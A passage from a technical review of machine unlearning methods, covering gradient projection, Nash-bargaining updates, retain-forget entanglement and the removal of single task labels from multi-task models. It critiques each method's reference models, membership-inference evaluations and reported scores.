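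This rule protects only the average retained loss, so one example can get worse if another gets better. Shamsian, Shaar and colleagues (2025), in *Go Beyond Your Means*, instead protect every retained example in a small batch. Their method, OrthoGrad, computes a gradient for each one and finds perpendicular unit vectors $q_1,\dots,q_k$ that span all of them. With $g_f$ as the gradient of the ordinary loss on the forgotten examples, it removes every component along those vectors:

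$$g_f^{\perp}=g_f-\sum_{i=1}^{k}(g_f\cdot q_i)\,q_i.$$

OrthoGrad then combines gradient ascent along $g_f^{\perp}$ with an ordinary training step on the retained batch. To limit the damage further, it trains only a small set of added parameters, called low-rank adapters, and merges them into the model at the end.

The main test used Whisper-Tiny, a speech recognition model. Shamsian and colleagues tried to make it unable to transcribe one speaker and averaged the results over five speakers. The table gives the percentage of words the model got wrong, which should be high for the forgotten speaker and low for the general test set.

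| Method | New recordings of the forgotten speaker | General test set |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.1 | 11.1 |
| Projection using the average retained gradient | 64.3 | 29.4 |
| Projection using each example's gradient | 96.4 | 26.9 |
| Each example's gradient, with adapters | 81.2 | 16.4 |
| Full OrthoGrad | 98.5 | 14.0 |
| GDR-GMA (an earlier method using average gradients) | 94.8 | 32.5 |

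Projecting from each example's gradient mainly made OrthoGrad more reliable. The standard deviation of the test error fell from 14.1 percentage points to 0.6, while the mean fell by only 2.5 points. The adapters affected the mean more, so the projection alone does not explain OrthoGrad's advantage.

Making a speaker impossible to transcribe also differs from deleting that speaker's data. A model never trained on someone's voice would presumably transcribe it about as well as any other new voice. OrthoGrad meets a request not to be transcribed, but the resulting model is probably far from one retrained without the speaker's data.

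Shamsian and colleagues also tested OrthoGrad on images, with a target closer to retraining. Using only 10,000 retained images, they removed 5,000 random images from an ImageNet classifier and stopped when accuracy on the removed images had fallen to about 81.1%, the original model's accuracy on new images. Accuracy on new images fell to 78.2% with OrthoGrad and 75.5% with GDR-GMA. When they removed whole classes, a method that weakens the parameters most important to the forgotten data did slightly better than OrthoGrad.

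A developer without the original training data would have to use substitute images as the retain set. In one such test, the model was trained on CIFAR-10 and the retain images came from another source. Removing random training images with OrthoGrad lowered test accuracy from 82.0% to 68.4%. Test accuracy was no higher with the other methods that came near the forgetting target.

### Bargaining between forgetting and keeping

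Wu and Harandi (2025), in *MUNBa*, treat the two objectives as players who must agree on a step. Again let $g_r$ be the gradient of the retained loss and $g_u$ that of a loss that falls as the model forgets. Each player's gain from moving against $d$ is the dot product of $d$ with its own gradient. Following the economist's model known as Nash bargaining, they choose the $d$ of limited length that maximises

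$$\log(g_r\cdot d)+\log(g_u\cdot d).$$

A logarithm falls without limit as its argument approaches zero, so the rule never sacrifices one player entirely to the other.

Their lemma says that a step that helps both players exists unless the gradients are exactly opposed. The proof in the supplement to *MUNBa* scales both gradients to length 1, writes $c$ for the cosine of the angle between them, and tries $d=a\,g_r+(1-a)\,g_u$. The players' gains are then

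$$g_r\cdot d=a+c(1-a),\qquad g_u\cdot d=ca+(1-a).$$

Suppose an update combines the two objectives' unit-normalized gradients with weights $a$ and $1-a$, and let $c$ be the cosine between those gradients. The combined direction has a positive inner product with both gradients when $a$ lies strictly between $-c/(1-c)$ and $1/(1-c)$, so a small enough descent step improves both objectives. For conflicting gradients with $-1<c<0$, this interval contains $a=\tfrac12$. At $c=-1$ the interval is empty, and no choice of $a$ gives a step that improves both.

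The conditions for the best bargain lead to a simple answer. Scale both gradients to the same length and add them, so that the step lies halfway between their directions:

$$d\ \propto\ \frac{g_r}{\|g_r\|}+\frac{g_u}{\|g_u\|}.$$

This stops the larger gradient from dominating. Each player gets a fraction $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$ of the first-order gain it would get from a step of equal length along its own gradient. This fraction is one half when the gradients are 120 degrees apart, but only 0.07 at 172 degrees. The lemma therefore guarantees that progress is possible, but it may be very slow.

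Wu and Harandi's published closed-form weight for the forgetting gradient does not satisfy their own conditions. It is too small by a factor of $1-c^2$, and at angles above about 128 degrees the step would make forgetting worse. They report that the two gradients contributed equally in their runs, which is consistent with the correct weight, so the mistake may be only in the text.

MUNBa compared its models with retrained ones on three accuracies and a membership inference test, then averaged the four differences. The average gap was 0.10 percentage points after removing 10% of the people from a celebrity face dataset, and 0.97 after removing a random 10% of CIFAR-10, slightly smaller than SalUn's 1.24. But when half of CIFAR-10 was removed, the gap was 5.18 for MUNBa and 2.18 for SalUn. The accuracies were still close to those of retraining, and most of the gap came from the membership test.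 Balancing two gradients at each step therefore does not guarantee that the final model will resemble a retrained one.

### Retained data close to the forget set

*Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the retained data into an adjacent set, which is similar to the forgotten data, and a remote set, which is not. In the main experiment, a network sorts the images of CIFAR-100 into 20 broad categories. The forgotten images show aquarium fish, the adjacent ones show other kinds of fish, and the remote ones show everything else.

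Their method has two phases. It begins by raising the loss on the forgotten images, $L_f$, while holding the loss on the remote ones, $L_{\text{rem}}$, near its original value. If $\Delta$ is the change in $L_{\text{rem}}$ so far, the model minimises

$$-L_f+\lambda\Delta+\tfrac{\mu}{2}\Delta^2.$$

After each step the method adds $\mu\Delta$ to $\lambda$, so the penalty grows while the remote loss stays too high. This phase ignores the other fish, and the model becomes worse at recognising them.

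The next phase repairs that damage by training on the other fish. Before each step, it removes the parts of their gradient that lie along the gradients of the forgotten and remote losses, so neither of those losses should change to first order.

With plain projection, the average loss on the aquarium fish stayed almost constant, but the model unexpectedly began to recognise some of them again. Training on other fish lowered the loss on the aquarium fish that resembled them, while the loss on the rest rose enough to keep the average steady. This recovery may not show up in an average, because one very bad prediction can offset several good ones.

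Cheng and colleagues therefore constrain the whole distribution of losses. They sort the forgotten images' losses before the repair, $b_1\le\dots\le b_N$, and during it, $a_1\le\dots\le a_N$. The squared Wasserstein-2 distance between the two lists is

$$W_2^2=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(a_i-b_i)^2.$$

The projection replaces $L_f$ with an equal mixture of the average forgotten loss and this distance. The distance grows when some losses fall sharply while others rise, even if the average stays the same.

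They also prove a bound on how much the model can relearn. With 20 categories, a correct answer has a loss of at most $\log 20\approx 3.0$. If every forgotten image starts the repair with a loss of at least $m$ and the mixture stays exactly constant, accuracy on those images cannot exceed $1/(m-3.0)^2$. For $m=10$, this limit is about 2%.

The table shows accuracy in per cent. The forgotten images come from the training set, and the other two columns use new images.

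| Model | Forgotten aquarium fish | Other fish | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100.0 | 80.0 | 85.3 |
| Retraining | 38.4 | 83.9 | 83.4 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 0.0 | 78.2 | 81.1 |
| MUNBa | 33.8 | 69.8 | 75.3 |
| SalUn | 3.2 | 34.9 | 71.8 |
| GDR-GMA | 4.9 | 22.3 | 79.9 |
| DELETE (trains the model to copy adjusted outputs) | 0.0 | 2.8 | 82.1 |

The two-phase method preserved accuracy on the other fish much better than the other methods that brought accuracy on aquarium fish close to zero. But retraining does not lower accuracy that far, since a model trained without aquarium fish still puts 38.4% of them in the category "fish" because it has learned from other fish. Cheng and colleagues state that they aim to reduce performance on the forgotten data as far as possible.

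Judged against a retrained model, the rejected plain projection was arguably better than the version with the distribution constraint. It left 18.9% accuracy on the forgotten fish and 87.0% on new images of other fish, both closer to the retrained model's figures. The constraint corrects a failure only if the developer wants the model to get every forgotten image wrong.

Forgetting and retention conflict less when the labels to be forgotten are errors. Cheng and colleagues trained a text classifier on data that included toxic sentences about LGBTQ people wrongly labelled as normal, then removed the effect of those labels. The model's agreement with the wrong labels fell from 85.1% to 12.0%, close to the 8.6% achieved by retraining. It still correctly classified 88.9% of the non-toxic sentences about the same people, compared with 93.7% after retraining.

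Another experiment defined the forget set by attributes. The classifier sorted celebrity photographs by gender and smiling, and the forget set contained women in one category whom the dataset labelled neither young nor wearing glasses. After unlearning, accuracy on new photographs fell from 81.4% to 25.5% for that group and from 89.9% to 75.1% for the other women in the category. Unlearning made the classifier fail on people with certain attributes, but the experiment did not show whether the model had lost its information about age or glasses.

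For Anna's request, the gym could treat "squatting", the retained label on her photograph, as the only adjacent label and the labels on other members' photographs as remote. But Cheng and colleagues tested only single-task classifiers, in which no forgotten example was also a retained one.

### What projection cannot do

Projection protects the retained data in the current batch, or their average. How well it protects other retained data depends on how similar their gradients are to the batch's. A gym that samples 64 photographs at a time might not sample Anna's for many steps, so it would need to include her action label in every batch to protect it.

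Even for sampled data, the guarantee holds only for very small steps. Cheng and colleagues prove that the protected losses change by an amount proportional to the square of the step size, and many such changes can add up. At a minimum of the retained loss, the average gradient is zero, so projection leaves the step unchanged. The step can still raise the loss because the loss is curved, as the plain forgetting step did in the earlier two-parameter example.

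The opposite problem arises when the forgotten and retained gradients are nearly parallel. If the angle between them is $\varphi$, projection leaves a fraction $\sin\varphi$ of the forgotten gradient's length, and following the remainder raises the forgotten loss at only $\sin^2\varphi$ of the original rate. At 10 degrees, these fractions are 17% and 3%. Larger steps would speed up forgetting but weaken the first-order protection. The name and action label on Anna's photograph could easily produce such gradients if both tasks rely on the same features of her image.

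Protecting more examples leaves fewer directions for the forgetting update. At an exact minimum of the original loss, the gradients of the forgotten and retained examples add up to zero. The average gradient of the forgotten examples is therefore a linear combination of the retained gradients, and a method that projected away every retained gradient would have no direction in which to start. OrthoGrad can avoid this because it protects only a small batch at each step, and because training usually stops before an exact minimum.

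Projection also holds the losses on retained tasks constant rather than approximating a model retrained without the deleted data, so it suits corrections better than deletion requests. Restricting the update to directions that are important only for the forgotten task has the same limitation.

### Relaxing the protection

A developer can also stop protecting the retained data nearest the forget set if those data block forgetting. *When Retain Constraints Conflict* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with tables of medical and income data, converted to text for a language model. Every row uses the same column names and similar values, so a forgotten patient may closely resemble many retained ones.

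Their method, Conflict-Aware Unlearning, measures how far each retained row lies from the forgotten rows. For numerical columns, let $x_a$ be the row's value in column $a$, and let $\mu_a$ and $\sigma_a$ be the mean and standard deviation of that column among the forgotten rows. With $k$ columns, the distance is

$$\sqrt{\frac1k\sum_a\left(\frac{x_a-\mu_a}{\sigma_a}\right)^2}.$$

The method finds the distance within which the closest 30% of the forgotten rows lie and stops protecting any retained row within that distance. It then pushes the model's internal representation of the forgotten text towards a random direction while keeping the representations of the remaining protected rows close to the original.

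Liu and colleagues also tried to remove chosen columns, which is close to a partial request. In the forgotten rows, they applied the forgetting objective only to the words for those columns' names and values. They ran a membership inference attack, scored from 0 to 1, on each model and judged success by how close the score was to a retrained model's.

With a 3-billion-parameter model and forgotten rows that closely resembled the retained ones, the gap on data about diabetic eye disease was 0.059, compared with 0.127 for the best of the other unlearning methods. On a diabetes dataset, however, unlearning made the gap worse, raising it from 0.007 to 0.017.

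The retrained model was also the wrong reference for this request. Liu and colleagues trained it without the forgotten rows, but they should have kept those rows and removed only the chosen columns. The retrained model still learned from those columns in every other row, so a small gap between it and the unlearned model does not show that the unlearned model forgot them. Liu and colleagues also do not name the columns they removed.

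Liu and colleagues' income results are even harder to interpret, because nearly identical figures appear under different methods in different tables. One table lists a gap of about 0.042 for the new method. Another, which describes the removal of whole rows, lists about the same gap for an older method, RMU, and a gap of 0.285 for the new method. Until they correct this, readers cannot tell from the income data which method did better.

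Relaxing protection near the forget set is the opposite of Cheng and colleagues' approach, and it suits different requests. A developer may accept some damage to the model's performance on patients who resemble a forgotten one, though Liu and colleagues themselves warn that such damage needs careful checking. In Anna's case, the retained label nearest to her name is "squatting" on the same photograph, so a rule that dropped the nearest retained data would stop protecting the label she asked the gym to keep.

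## Removing one task's labels from chosen examples

Huang and colleagues instead give that label extra protection. Their method, the first built for partial requests to a multi-task model, would sample "squatting" on Anna's photograph separately from the other retained labels, so that it influences every step. They developed it after finding that existing methods could reduce a multi-task model's performance on retained data by up to 25%.

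### A small change to frozen weights

The method freezes the trained weights and learns a correction to add to them. If $W^*$ is a layer's weight matrix, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the unlearned layer is

$$\widetilde W=W^*+BA^\top,$$

where $A$ has $k$ rows, $B$ has $d$ rows, and both have only $r$ columns. Huang and colleagues set $r$ to 16. In a layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs, $A$ and $B$ together have 32,768 entries, while $W^*$ has over a million. All the tasks share this low-rank adapter, and the task heads stay as they were.

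Each task $t$ then gets its own $s$ directions within the 16-dimensional space of the adapter's columns. These directions are the columns of a matrix $U_t$, and $P_t=U_tU_t^\top$ projects onto their span. Before an update for task $t$, the method replaces the gradient $G$ with $GP_t$. A penalty on $\|U_t^\top U_{t'}\|_F^2$ pushes the directions of different tasks toward being orthogonal. Three tasks can have fully orthogonal directions only if $3s\le16$, which allows at most five directions per task, but the paper gives no value for $s$.

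A theorem in the paper limits how closely two tasks' gradients can align after projection. If the subspaces are fully orthogonal, so are the projected gradients. This doesn't guarantee that unlearning one task leaves the other unaffected, because every task uses the whole adapter. For example, an adapter might have two directions, one for identification and one for action recognition, with a gradient of $(1,0)$ for the name label and $(1,1)$ for the action label. Projection turns the second gradient into $(0,1)$, which is orthogonal to the first. But a step of size $\eta$ along $(1,0)$ changes the action loss by $\eta$, because that loss depends on both directions.

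Work on image generators gives another reason for caution. In *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) combined adapters that had each learned one concept, such as an object or a style. They found that keeping the adapters' outputs strictly orthogonal did not separate the concepts.

### Three projections in a row

The next stage protects the retained labels directly. Let $G_f$ be the gradient of the loss on the forgotten labels and $G_r$ the gradient of the loss on some of the retained labels. The method removes the part of $G_f$ that lies along $G_r$, even when the two don't conflict, whereas gradient surgery does so only when they do. It repeats this step for each of the three retained cells of the grid. For Anna's request, it would start with other members' action labels, then use other members' names, and finish with the label "squatting"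 on her own photograph.

The pseudocode projects all the gradients in a task's turn with the same $P_t$. To first order, this closes the gap in the earlier guarantee, because a step that stays inside the subspace and is orthogonal to the projected retained gradient is also orthogonal to the full retained gradient. In the two-direction example, however, the projected action gradient is $(1,0)$, the same as the name's. Removing it from the name's gradient leaves zero, so no update remains for forgetting the name.

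Projecting three times, one after another, also protects less than projecting once against all three gradients. A second theorem shows that a single projection removes nearly all the overlap with one retained gradient, but a later projection can bring back what an earlier one removed. Suppose the forgetting gradient is $(1,1,1)$, the gradient for other members' action labels is $(1,0,0)$ and the gradient for "squatting" is $(-1,1,0)$. The first projection gives $(0,1,1)$ and the second gives $(0.5,\,0.5,\,1)$. Ascent along this vector leaves the loss on "squatting" unchanged but raises the loss on other members' action labels at half the original rate. The OrthoGrad method of Shamsian and colleagues projects against all of a batch's retained gradients at once. Here it would give $(0,0,1)$, and ascent along that vector changes neither loss.

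Only the last of the three projections is therefore sure to hold. Huang and colleagues call their order a practical choice and do not test others. It suits partial requests, though, because the projection for the label on the affected photograph comes last.

Finally, the method combines forgetting with ordinary training on the retained labels:

$$A\leftarrow A-\eta_1G_r+\eta_2G_f^{\perp},$$

and likewise for $B$. Here $G_r$ is the sum of the three retained gradients and $G_f^\perp$ is what remains of the forgetting gradient. In the experiments $\eta_1$ was 1 and $\eta_2$ was 0.1, so retention had ten times the weight of forgetting. If each retained gradient is an average over its own small batch, the single label "squatting" counts as much in that sum as the 9,999 other names.

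### How the experiments worked

The tests covered segmentation (marking out objects), depth and surface normals on NYUv2, and classification and detection on PASCAL. *Task Prototype-Based Knowledge Retrieval for Multi-Task Learning from Partially Annotated Data* (2026) lists 795 training and 654 test images for NYUv2, so 10% of the training set is about 80 images to forget. Huang and colleagues averaged their results over ten random choices of those images. During unlearning, every method could use only a tenth of the retained data.

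The main network was ViT-L, which relates every part of an image to every other part. The experiments on NYUv2 also used Swin-L, which works mostly within small windows. The experiments compared the proposed method with six older ones, including OrthoGrad, NegGrad+ and SCRUB. SCRUB trains the model being unlearned to match a teacher model on retained data and to differ from it on forgotten data.

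For each task, they measured accuracy on retained, forgotten and new images. Depth accuracy, for example, is the share of pixels whose predicted depth is within a factor of 1.25 of the truth, and a normal counts as correct if it is within 30 degrees of the truth. They also ran a membership inference attack, based on the assumption that images with a low error were in the training data. Its score is the probability that a forgotten image has a lower error than a new one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

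### Working out the score

The Unlearning Impact Score (UIS) combines these four measurements. For task $t$, let $m_{t,j}$ be the unlearned model's result on measurement $j$ and $\bar m_{t,j}$ the result it should have had. With $K$ tasks,

$$\text{UIS}=\frac1K\sum_{t=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{4}\frac{|m_{t,j}-\bar m_{t,j}|}{\bar m_{t,j}}.$$

A perfect score is zero, and scores can exceed 100%. In a partial request, the forgotten task's target comes from the retrained model and the other tasks' targets come from the original model. When a request covers every task, the published scores match a calculation that takes all the targets from the retrained model.

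The table covers the removal of segmentation labels with ViT-L. Each cell gives the new method's result, the target and the relative deviation between them.

| Measurement | Segmentation (removed) | Depth (kept) | Normals (kept) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained images | 0.860, target 0.940: 0.085 | 0.850, target 0.857: 0.009 | 0.632, target 0.671: 0.059 |
| Forgotten images | 0.752, target 0.764: 0.016 | 0.870, target 0.860: 0.012 | 0.632, target 0.674: 0.063 |
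| New images | 0.707, target 0.752: 0.059 | 0.709, target 0.713: 0.006 | 0.556, target 0.605: 0.080 |
| Membership attack | 0.555, target 0.550: 0.008 | 0.630, target 0.627: 0.005 | 0.577, target 0.615: 0.061 |
| Sum | 0.168 | 0.032 | 0.263 |

The three sums average 0.154, which gives the reported score of 15.4%. More than half of the total deviation comes from surface normals, a task that unlearning should not have affected.

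This damage more likely comes from something common to the segmentation and depth runs, such as further training on a small part of the data, than from task-level interference. Interference should appear mainly on the photographs that lost a label, but accuracy on surface normals fell by about four percentage points on retained and forgotten images alike. It also fell to almost exactly the same values whether the developers removed segmentation labels or depth labels.

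The score also counts improvements as errors. The model estimated depth slightly better on the forgotten images than the original had, and this added 0.012 to the sum.

### Comparison with an untouched model

The next table adds a baseline, which is the score of the original model before it has forgotten anything, calculated with the same formula from published results. All figures are percentages for ViT-L, and lower is better.

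| Labels removed | Original model, unchanged | Best older method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 33.4 | 29.7 (SCRUB) | 15.4 |
| Depth | 22.1 | 20.7 (OrthoGrad) | 12.3 |
| Normals | 17.3 | 23.5 (OrthoGrad) | 12.4 |
| Classification | 17.7 | 47.0 (SCRUB) | 17.0 |
| Detection | 35.2 | 41.2 (SCRUB) | 19.2 |
| All three NYUv2 tasks | 72.7 | 28.6 (OrthoGrad) | 22.0 |
| Both PASCAL tasks | 52.9 | 35.8 (SSD) | 22.9 |

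Huang and colleagues report that their method lowers the score by 52.9% in partial requests, compared with the best older method for each. But the older methods are a weak standard, since only two of their 30 results (six methods on five partial requests) beat leaving the model alone. The new method improves on the untouched model by about 39% on average, but by less than one percentage point for classification.

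An untouched model does well because the score averages over tasks. When a developer wants to remove one of three tasks, the original model gets a perfect mark on the other two without forgetting anything.

Membership inference accounts for all of the new method's lead over the original model. Without the membership measurements, the original model scores better on all five partial requests. For segmentation, it scores 7.8% against the new method's 12.9%, where lower is better. Unlearning moved the model's accuracies further from their combined targets, mostly by harming performance on labels that should have stayed.

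That makes the stopping rule important. Huang and colleagues chose the version of the model whose membership score was closest to that of the retrained model, so the close match afterwards (0.555 against 0.550 for segmentation) is partly a result of selection. Their rule also requires a retrained model, and developers would use unlearning to avoid retraining. Shamsian and colleagues used the original model's accuracy on new data as their target, which needs no retraining. On NYUv2, this target would have been 0.756 for segmentation, 0.713 for depth and 0.605 for normals, each within about three percentage points of the retrained model's accuracy on the forgotten images.

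The new method compares better with older ones on the retained tasks, where it was designed to limit damage. When the request was to remove segmentation labels, SCRUB did as well as the new method on segmentation, with deviations summing to 0.170, but much worse on depth (0.226 against 0.032) and normals (0.496 against 0.263).

### Which protections matter

Huang and colleagues also removed parts of their method one at a time. The table shows the resulting scores, in per cent, for partial requests on NYUv2.

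| Part removed | Segmentation | Depth | Normals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.0 | 12.7 | 12.4 |
| Separate directions for each task | 20.5 | 19.5 | 20.7 |
| Protection of the same task on other images | 76.6 | 37.0 | 58.7 |
| Protection of other tasks on the forgotten images | 22.1 | 19.8 | 12.9 |
| Protection of other tasks on other images | 23.6 | 15.5 | 14.1 |

Protecting the same task on other images mattered most. Without this protection, removing the segmentation labels of about 80 photographs lowered segmentation accuracy from 0.871 to 0.280 on the retained images and from 0.707 to 0.280 on new ones, leaving the model nearly unable to segment. When the request covered all three tasks, removing the protection raised the score from 22.0% to 164.4%. At the gym, forgetting Anna's name without rehearsing other names could ruin identification for everyone.

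The other tasks on the forgotten images were less fragile. When segmentation labels were removed without protecting those tasks, depth accuracy on the forgotten images fell only slightly, from the original 0.860 to 0.841. The overall score for surface normals barely changed. However, the tasks on NYUv2 all describe the same scene, so these results may not carry over to a pair such as identification and action recognition.

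Using a separate direction for each task helped on all three requests. Surface normals benefited most, with accuracy on retained images about two to three percentage points higher than without separate directions. This supports the design, although the theorem behind it does not guarantee that tasks stay separate.

The first row of the ablation table differs slightly from the main results. After segmentation labels are removed, the full method's accuracy on the forgotten images is 0.797 in the ablation table and 0.752 in the main table, which is why the scores are 16.0% and 15.4% respectively. The difference is small compared with the effect of removing same-task protection, but similar in size to some of the other differences in the ablation table.

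### Other networks and larger forget sets

With Swin-L, the new method scored even better, at 14.0% for removing segmentation, 9.1% for depth and 10.6% for normals. The best older methods averaged 36.0% on these requests, and some of them collapsed. For example, after OrthoGrad removed normals, the model's accuracy on the retained images was 0.176, compared with 0.580 for the original model. With ViT-L, OrthoGrad had kept it at 0.579.

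Huang and colleagues suggest that Swin-L's more local features make it more sensitive to forgetting. Poor settings for the older methods could also explain the collapse. Huang and colleagues report using the same data for all the methods, but they do not describe how they chose the older methods' learning rates.

They then increased the forget set from 10% to 50% of the NYUv2 images. Their method's score stayed at roughly 20% to 25%, while SCRUB's rose above 200% for removing segmentation, depth or all three tasks. NegGrad+'s score often exceeded 50%. Most of this deterioration came from lower accuracy on retained and new images. They report only the combined score for this experiment, so the new method could have become worse on one task even though its score stayed stable.

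### The wrong retrained model

These scores all depend on a retrained model that apparently never trained on the forgotten images. Its results on NYUv2 support that reading, because it did about as well on those images as on new ones in every task:

| Task | Forgotten images | New images | Membership score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 0.764 | 0.752 | 0.550 |
| Depth | 0.689 | 0.703 | 0.452 |
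| Normals | 0.578 | 0.596 | 0.461 |

Such a model is the right standard for removing whole photographs, but the reference for a partial request should be a model trained with only one label removed from each chosen photograph.

A suitable reference model is easy to train. Li, Liu and Bilen (2021), in *Learning Multiple Dense Prediction Tasks from Partially Annotated Data*, studied multi-task training with some task labels missing. The simplest approach gives each missing label zero weight in the loss. The shared backbone then learns from every image, while each head learns only from the images with labels for its task. For NYUv2, a developer would need to retrain three models for every forget set, one for each task whose labels might be removed.

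The extra models would require more computation, but the amount should still be practical for datasets of this size. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) used a matched retrained model, with independent repeats, for each of 45 combinations of model and random seed.

The correct reference model would probably do better on the forgotten task than the one in the table, because its backbone would have learned from the same photographs through their other labels. The difference should be largest when a retained label implies the removed one, as depth does for normals. After removing normals, the new method had an accuracy of 0.549 on them for the forgotten images, which is already below the existing target of 0.578, and the correct target may be higher.

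The problem is clearest on PASCAL. After unlearning, the model's classification score was 0.830 on the forgotten images, lower than its 0.856 on new images. The retrained model scored 0.913 on the forgotten images without having seen them. *Position* argues that unlearning should not suppress an ability that the reference model has, and by that standard the method forgot too much.

The same model could still identify the objects in those photographs, with a detection score of 0.541 compared with the original model's 0.535. Because the detector labels each box with the object's name, anyone could still recover the deleted classification from its output. The method had therefore made the classification head worse without hiding the information that head used to provide.

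How well a correct reference would perform depends partly on how the developer trains it. Li, Liu and Bilen also developed a method that uses an image's existing labels to guide predictions of its missing ones. On street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, ordinary training with both labels on every image gave a segmentation score of 73.36%. With only one label per image, ordinary training scored 69.50% and their method scored 74.90%. Retraining with this method after a deletion request would recover some of the deleted information from the retained labels. A developer would have to decide whether that is a legitimate inference or a failure to forget.

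The full-task experiments are easier to interpret because the retrained model is the right reference for them. On NYUv2, the new method came close to the retrained model on the forgotten images for segmentation (0.754 against 0.764) and normals (0.570 against 0.578), but it forgot too little of the depth task (0.772 against 0.689). It also damaged segmentation on the retained images, where accuracy was 0.873, well below the retrained model's 0.940. It still beat every older method and the untouched model by a clear margin.

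### What an attacker could still learn

An attacker can still detect the forgotten photographs through the tasks whose labels were kept. After the removal of normals, the membership attack scored 0.986 through the segmentation head, up from 0.972 on the original model, and 0.657 through the depth head, up from 0.627. Unlearning therefore made the forgotten photographs slightly easier to detect through both heads. The heavy weight on these photographs' retained labels may be the reason, since accuracy on both tasks also rose for these photographs.

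Someone who wants to hide that their photograph was ever in the dataset needs full-task unlearning, after which the attack through segmentation scored 0.520.

The attack on the forgotten task has a different flaw, which is that it compares the forgotten photographs with new ones. It would be fairer to compare them with photographs that were used to train the other tasks but never had the label in question. A correctly retrained model might have a lower error on either of those groups than on new photographs, because its backbone was trained on the images. Lowering the membership score to that of a model never trained on the forgotten photographs could then be excessive.

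An average can also hide a few badly exposed people. If the attack could identify eight of the 80 forgotten photographs with certainty and had to guess about the others, its score would be

$$0.1\times1+0.9\times0.5=0.55,$$

almost the same as the score after segmentation was removed. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) had already argued that attacks based on a whole population can overestimate the privacy that unlearning provides, and that attacks should adapt to each example.

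*Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (Naderloui, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presents such an attack, called RULI. The attacker trains other models to learn how the outputs for a particular example differ between models that have unlearned it and models that have never seen it. RULI also focuses on especially vulnerable examples, because a random sample contains mostly safe ones. Against an unlearning method based on gradient ascent, it detected at least 20% of its targets in two image collections while wrongly flagging 1% of the examples that had never been in the training data.

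They distinguish this privacy test from a test of whether the unlearned model treats each example as a retrained model would. A method can pass one test and fail the other, and similar average accuracies don't show that it passes either. Huang and colleagues used random forget sets and a simple attack based on the size of the error, so their results may understate what a determined attacker could find.

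Huang and colleagues also did not examine the backbone. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports that unlearning can appear successful in a model's outputs while its internal features remain inconsistent with those of retrained models. Huang and colleagues' method also keeps the original weights and adds a low-rank correction, so anyone who obtained the correction could subtract it and restore the original model. Probing the backbone would show whether the merged weights still reveal the deleted labels.

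### Work since May 2026

Nobody seems to have replicated these experiments or published a reply to them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that working only with images is a limitation, and they plan to extend the work to text and audio. They also haven't yet tested the requests that motivate their paper, such as forgetting a person's identity while keeping that person's actions.

Related studies have since addressed narrower or different problems. *To forget is to preserve* (2026) removes chosen patients from a model that segments 3D medical scans, but the model has only one task and the request covers all of a patient's scans.

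*Reasoning-Aware Cross-Modal Association Unlearning in Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (November 2026) has a more similar aim. It tries to stop models that answer questions about both images and text from retrieving facts about a person from a picture, while still allowing them to answer text questions about the same facts. Because the facts are meant to stay in the model, the evaluation tests text questions separately and counts continued access through text as a success. The PASCAL evaluation, by contrast, did not examine the remaining route through the detection boxes.

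## Removing one label from a multi-label classifier

Huang and colleagues removed a task's labels from some photographs and kept them on the rest. A developer may instead want a model to stop predicting a label for everyone. Suppose the gym's model tags each photograph with yes-or-no labels, such as "squatting", "using weights" and "over fifty", and the gym decides to stop estimating anyone's age. This request covers a whole column in the grid of examples and tasks.

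### Deleting the output

A multi-label classifier turns an input into an internal representation $h$, then computes a separate probability for each label $k$:

$$p_k=\sigma(w_k\cdot h+b_k).$$

The function $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and the model assigns label $k$ when $p_k$ exceeds a threshold, usually one half.

The gym can therefore remove "over fifty" from the output by deleting that label's $w_k$ and $b_k$. Every other answer stays exactly the same, because no other label uses those numbers. But the backbone keeps whatever it learned from the age labels, and removing that is harder. Suppose the developer lowers the score of the forgotten label $u$ by changing $h$ by $-\eta w_u$. The score of a retained label $k$ then changes by

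$$-\eta\,w_k\cdot w_u.$$

If the two labels' weights point in similar directions, as they may when the labels often occur together, lowering one score lowers the other.

The reference model for removing the age label is retrained on every photograph, but without the age labels. *ViT-MUL* (2024) describes the second dataset of Choi and Na as celebrity photographs with three labels each: gender, age and whether the person is smiling. By contrast, requests on that dataset remove chosen people, and the model still predicts all three labels for everyone.

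### Choosing which weights to change

Hossain, Marasco and colleagues (2025), in *I Forgot About You*, tried to remove one facial attribute from a multi-label classifier by changing the weights most relevant to that attribute. They developed two methods, weight filtering and weight pruning.

Weight filtering starts with the sensitivity of each weight $w_i$ to each label $k$:

$$S_{ik}=\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{ik}}\right|,$$

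which measures how quickly the loss changes as the weight changes. The method multiplies a weight's sensitivity to the forgotten label by its sensitivity to each retained one. For example, a weight with sensitivity 0.8 to gender and 0.1 to brown hair has a product of 0.08, while one with sensitivities of 0.8 and 0.7 has a product of 0.56. The second weight serves both labels, so changing it is riskier. The method also uses influence functions to find the photographs that contributed most to the forgotten label, then sets the selected weights to zero or to small random values.

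The paper is inconsistent about which weights to select. Its formula resets weights whose sensitivity to the forgotten label is below a threshold, but a later passage describes zeroing those above it, and only the later version fits the aim of removing the label.

Weight pruning needs less computation. It scores each weight's importance as

$$I_{ik}=\alpha S_{ik}+\beta\,\tfrac12H_{ii}w_{ik}^2,$$

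where $H_{ii}$ is the curvature of the loss along that weight alone. The second term estimates how much the loss would rise if the developer set the weight to zero at a minimum. The method zeroes the least important quarter of the weights, multiplies the middle half by $\exp(-\lambda I_{ik})$ and trains the top quarter further at a reduced learning rate.

This rule makes sense if "importance" refers to the retained labels. But the paper describes it as importance to the forgotten label, in which case the method would delete the weights that matter least to gender and keep those that matter most.

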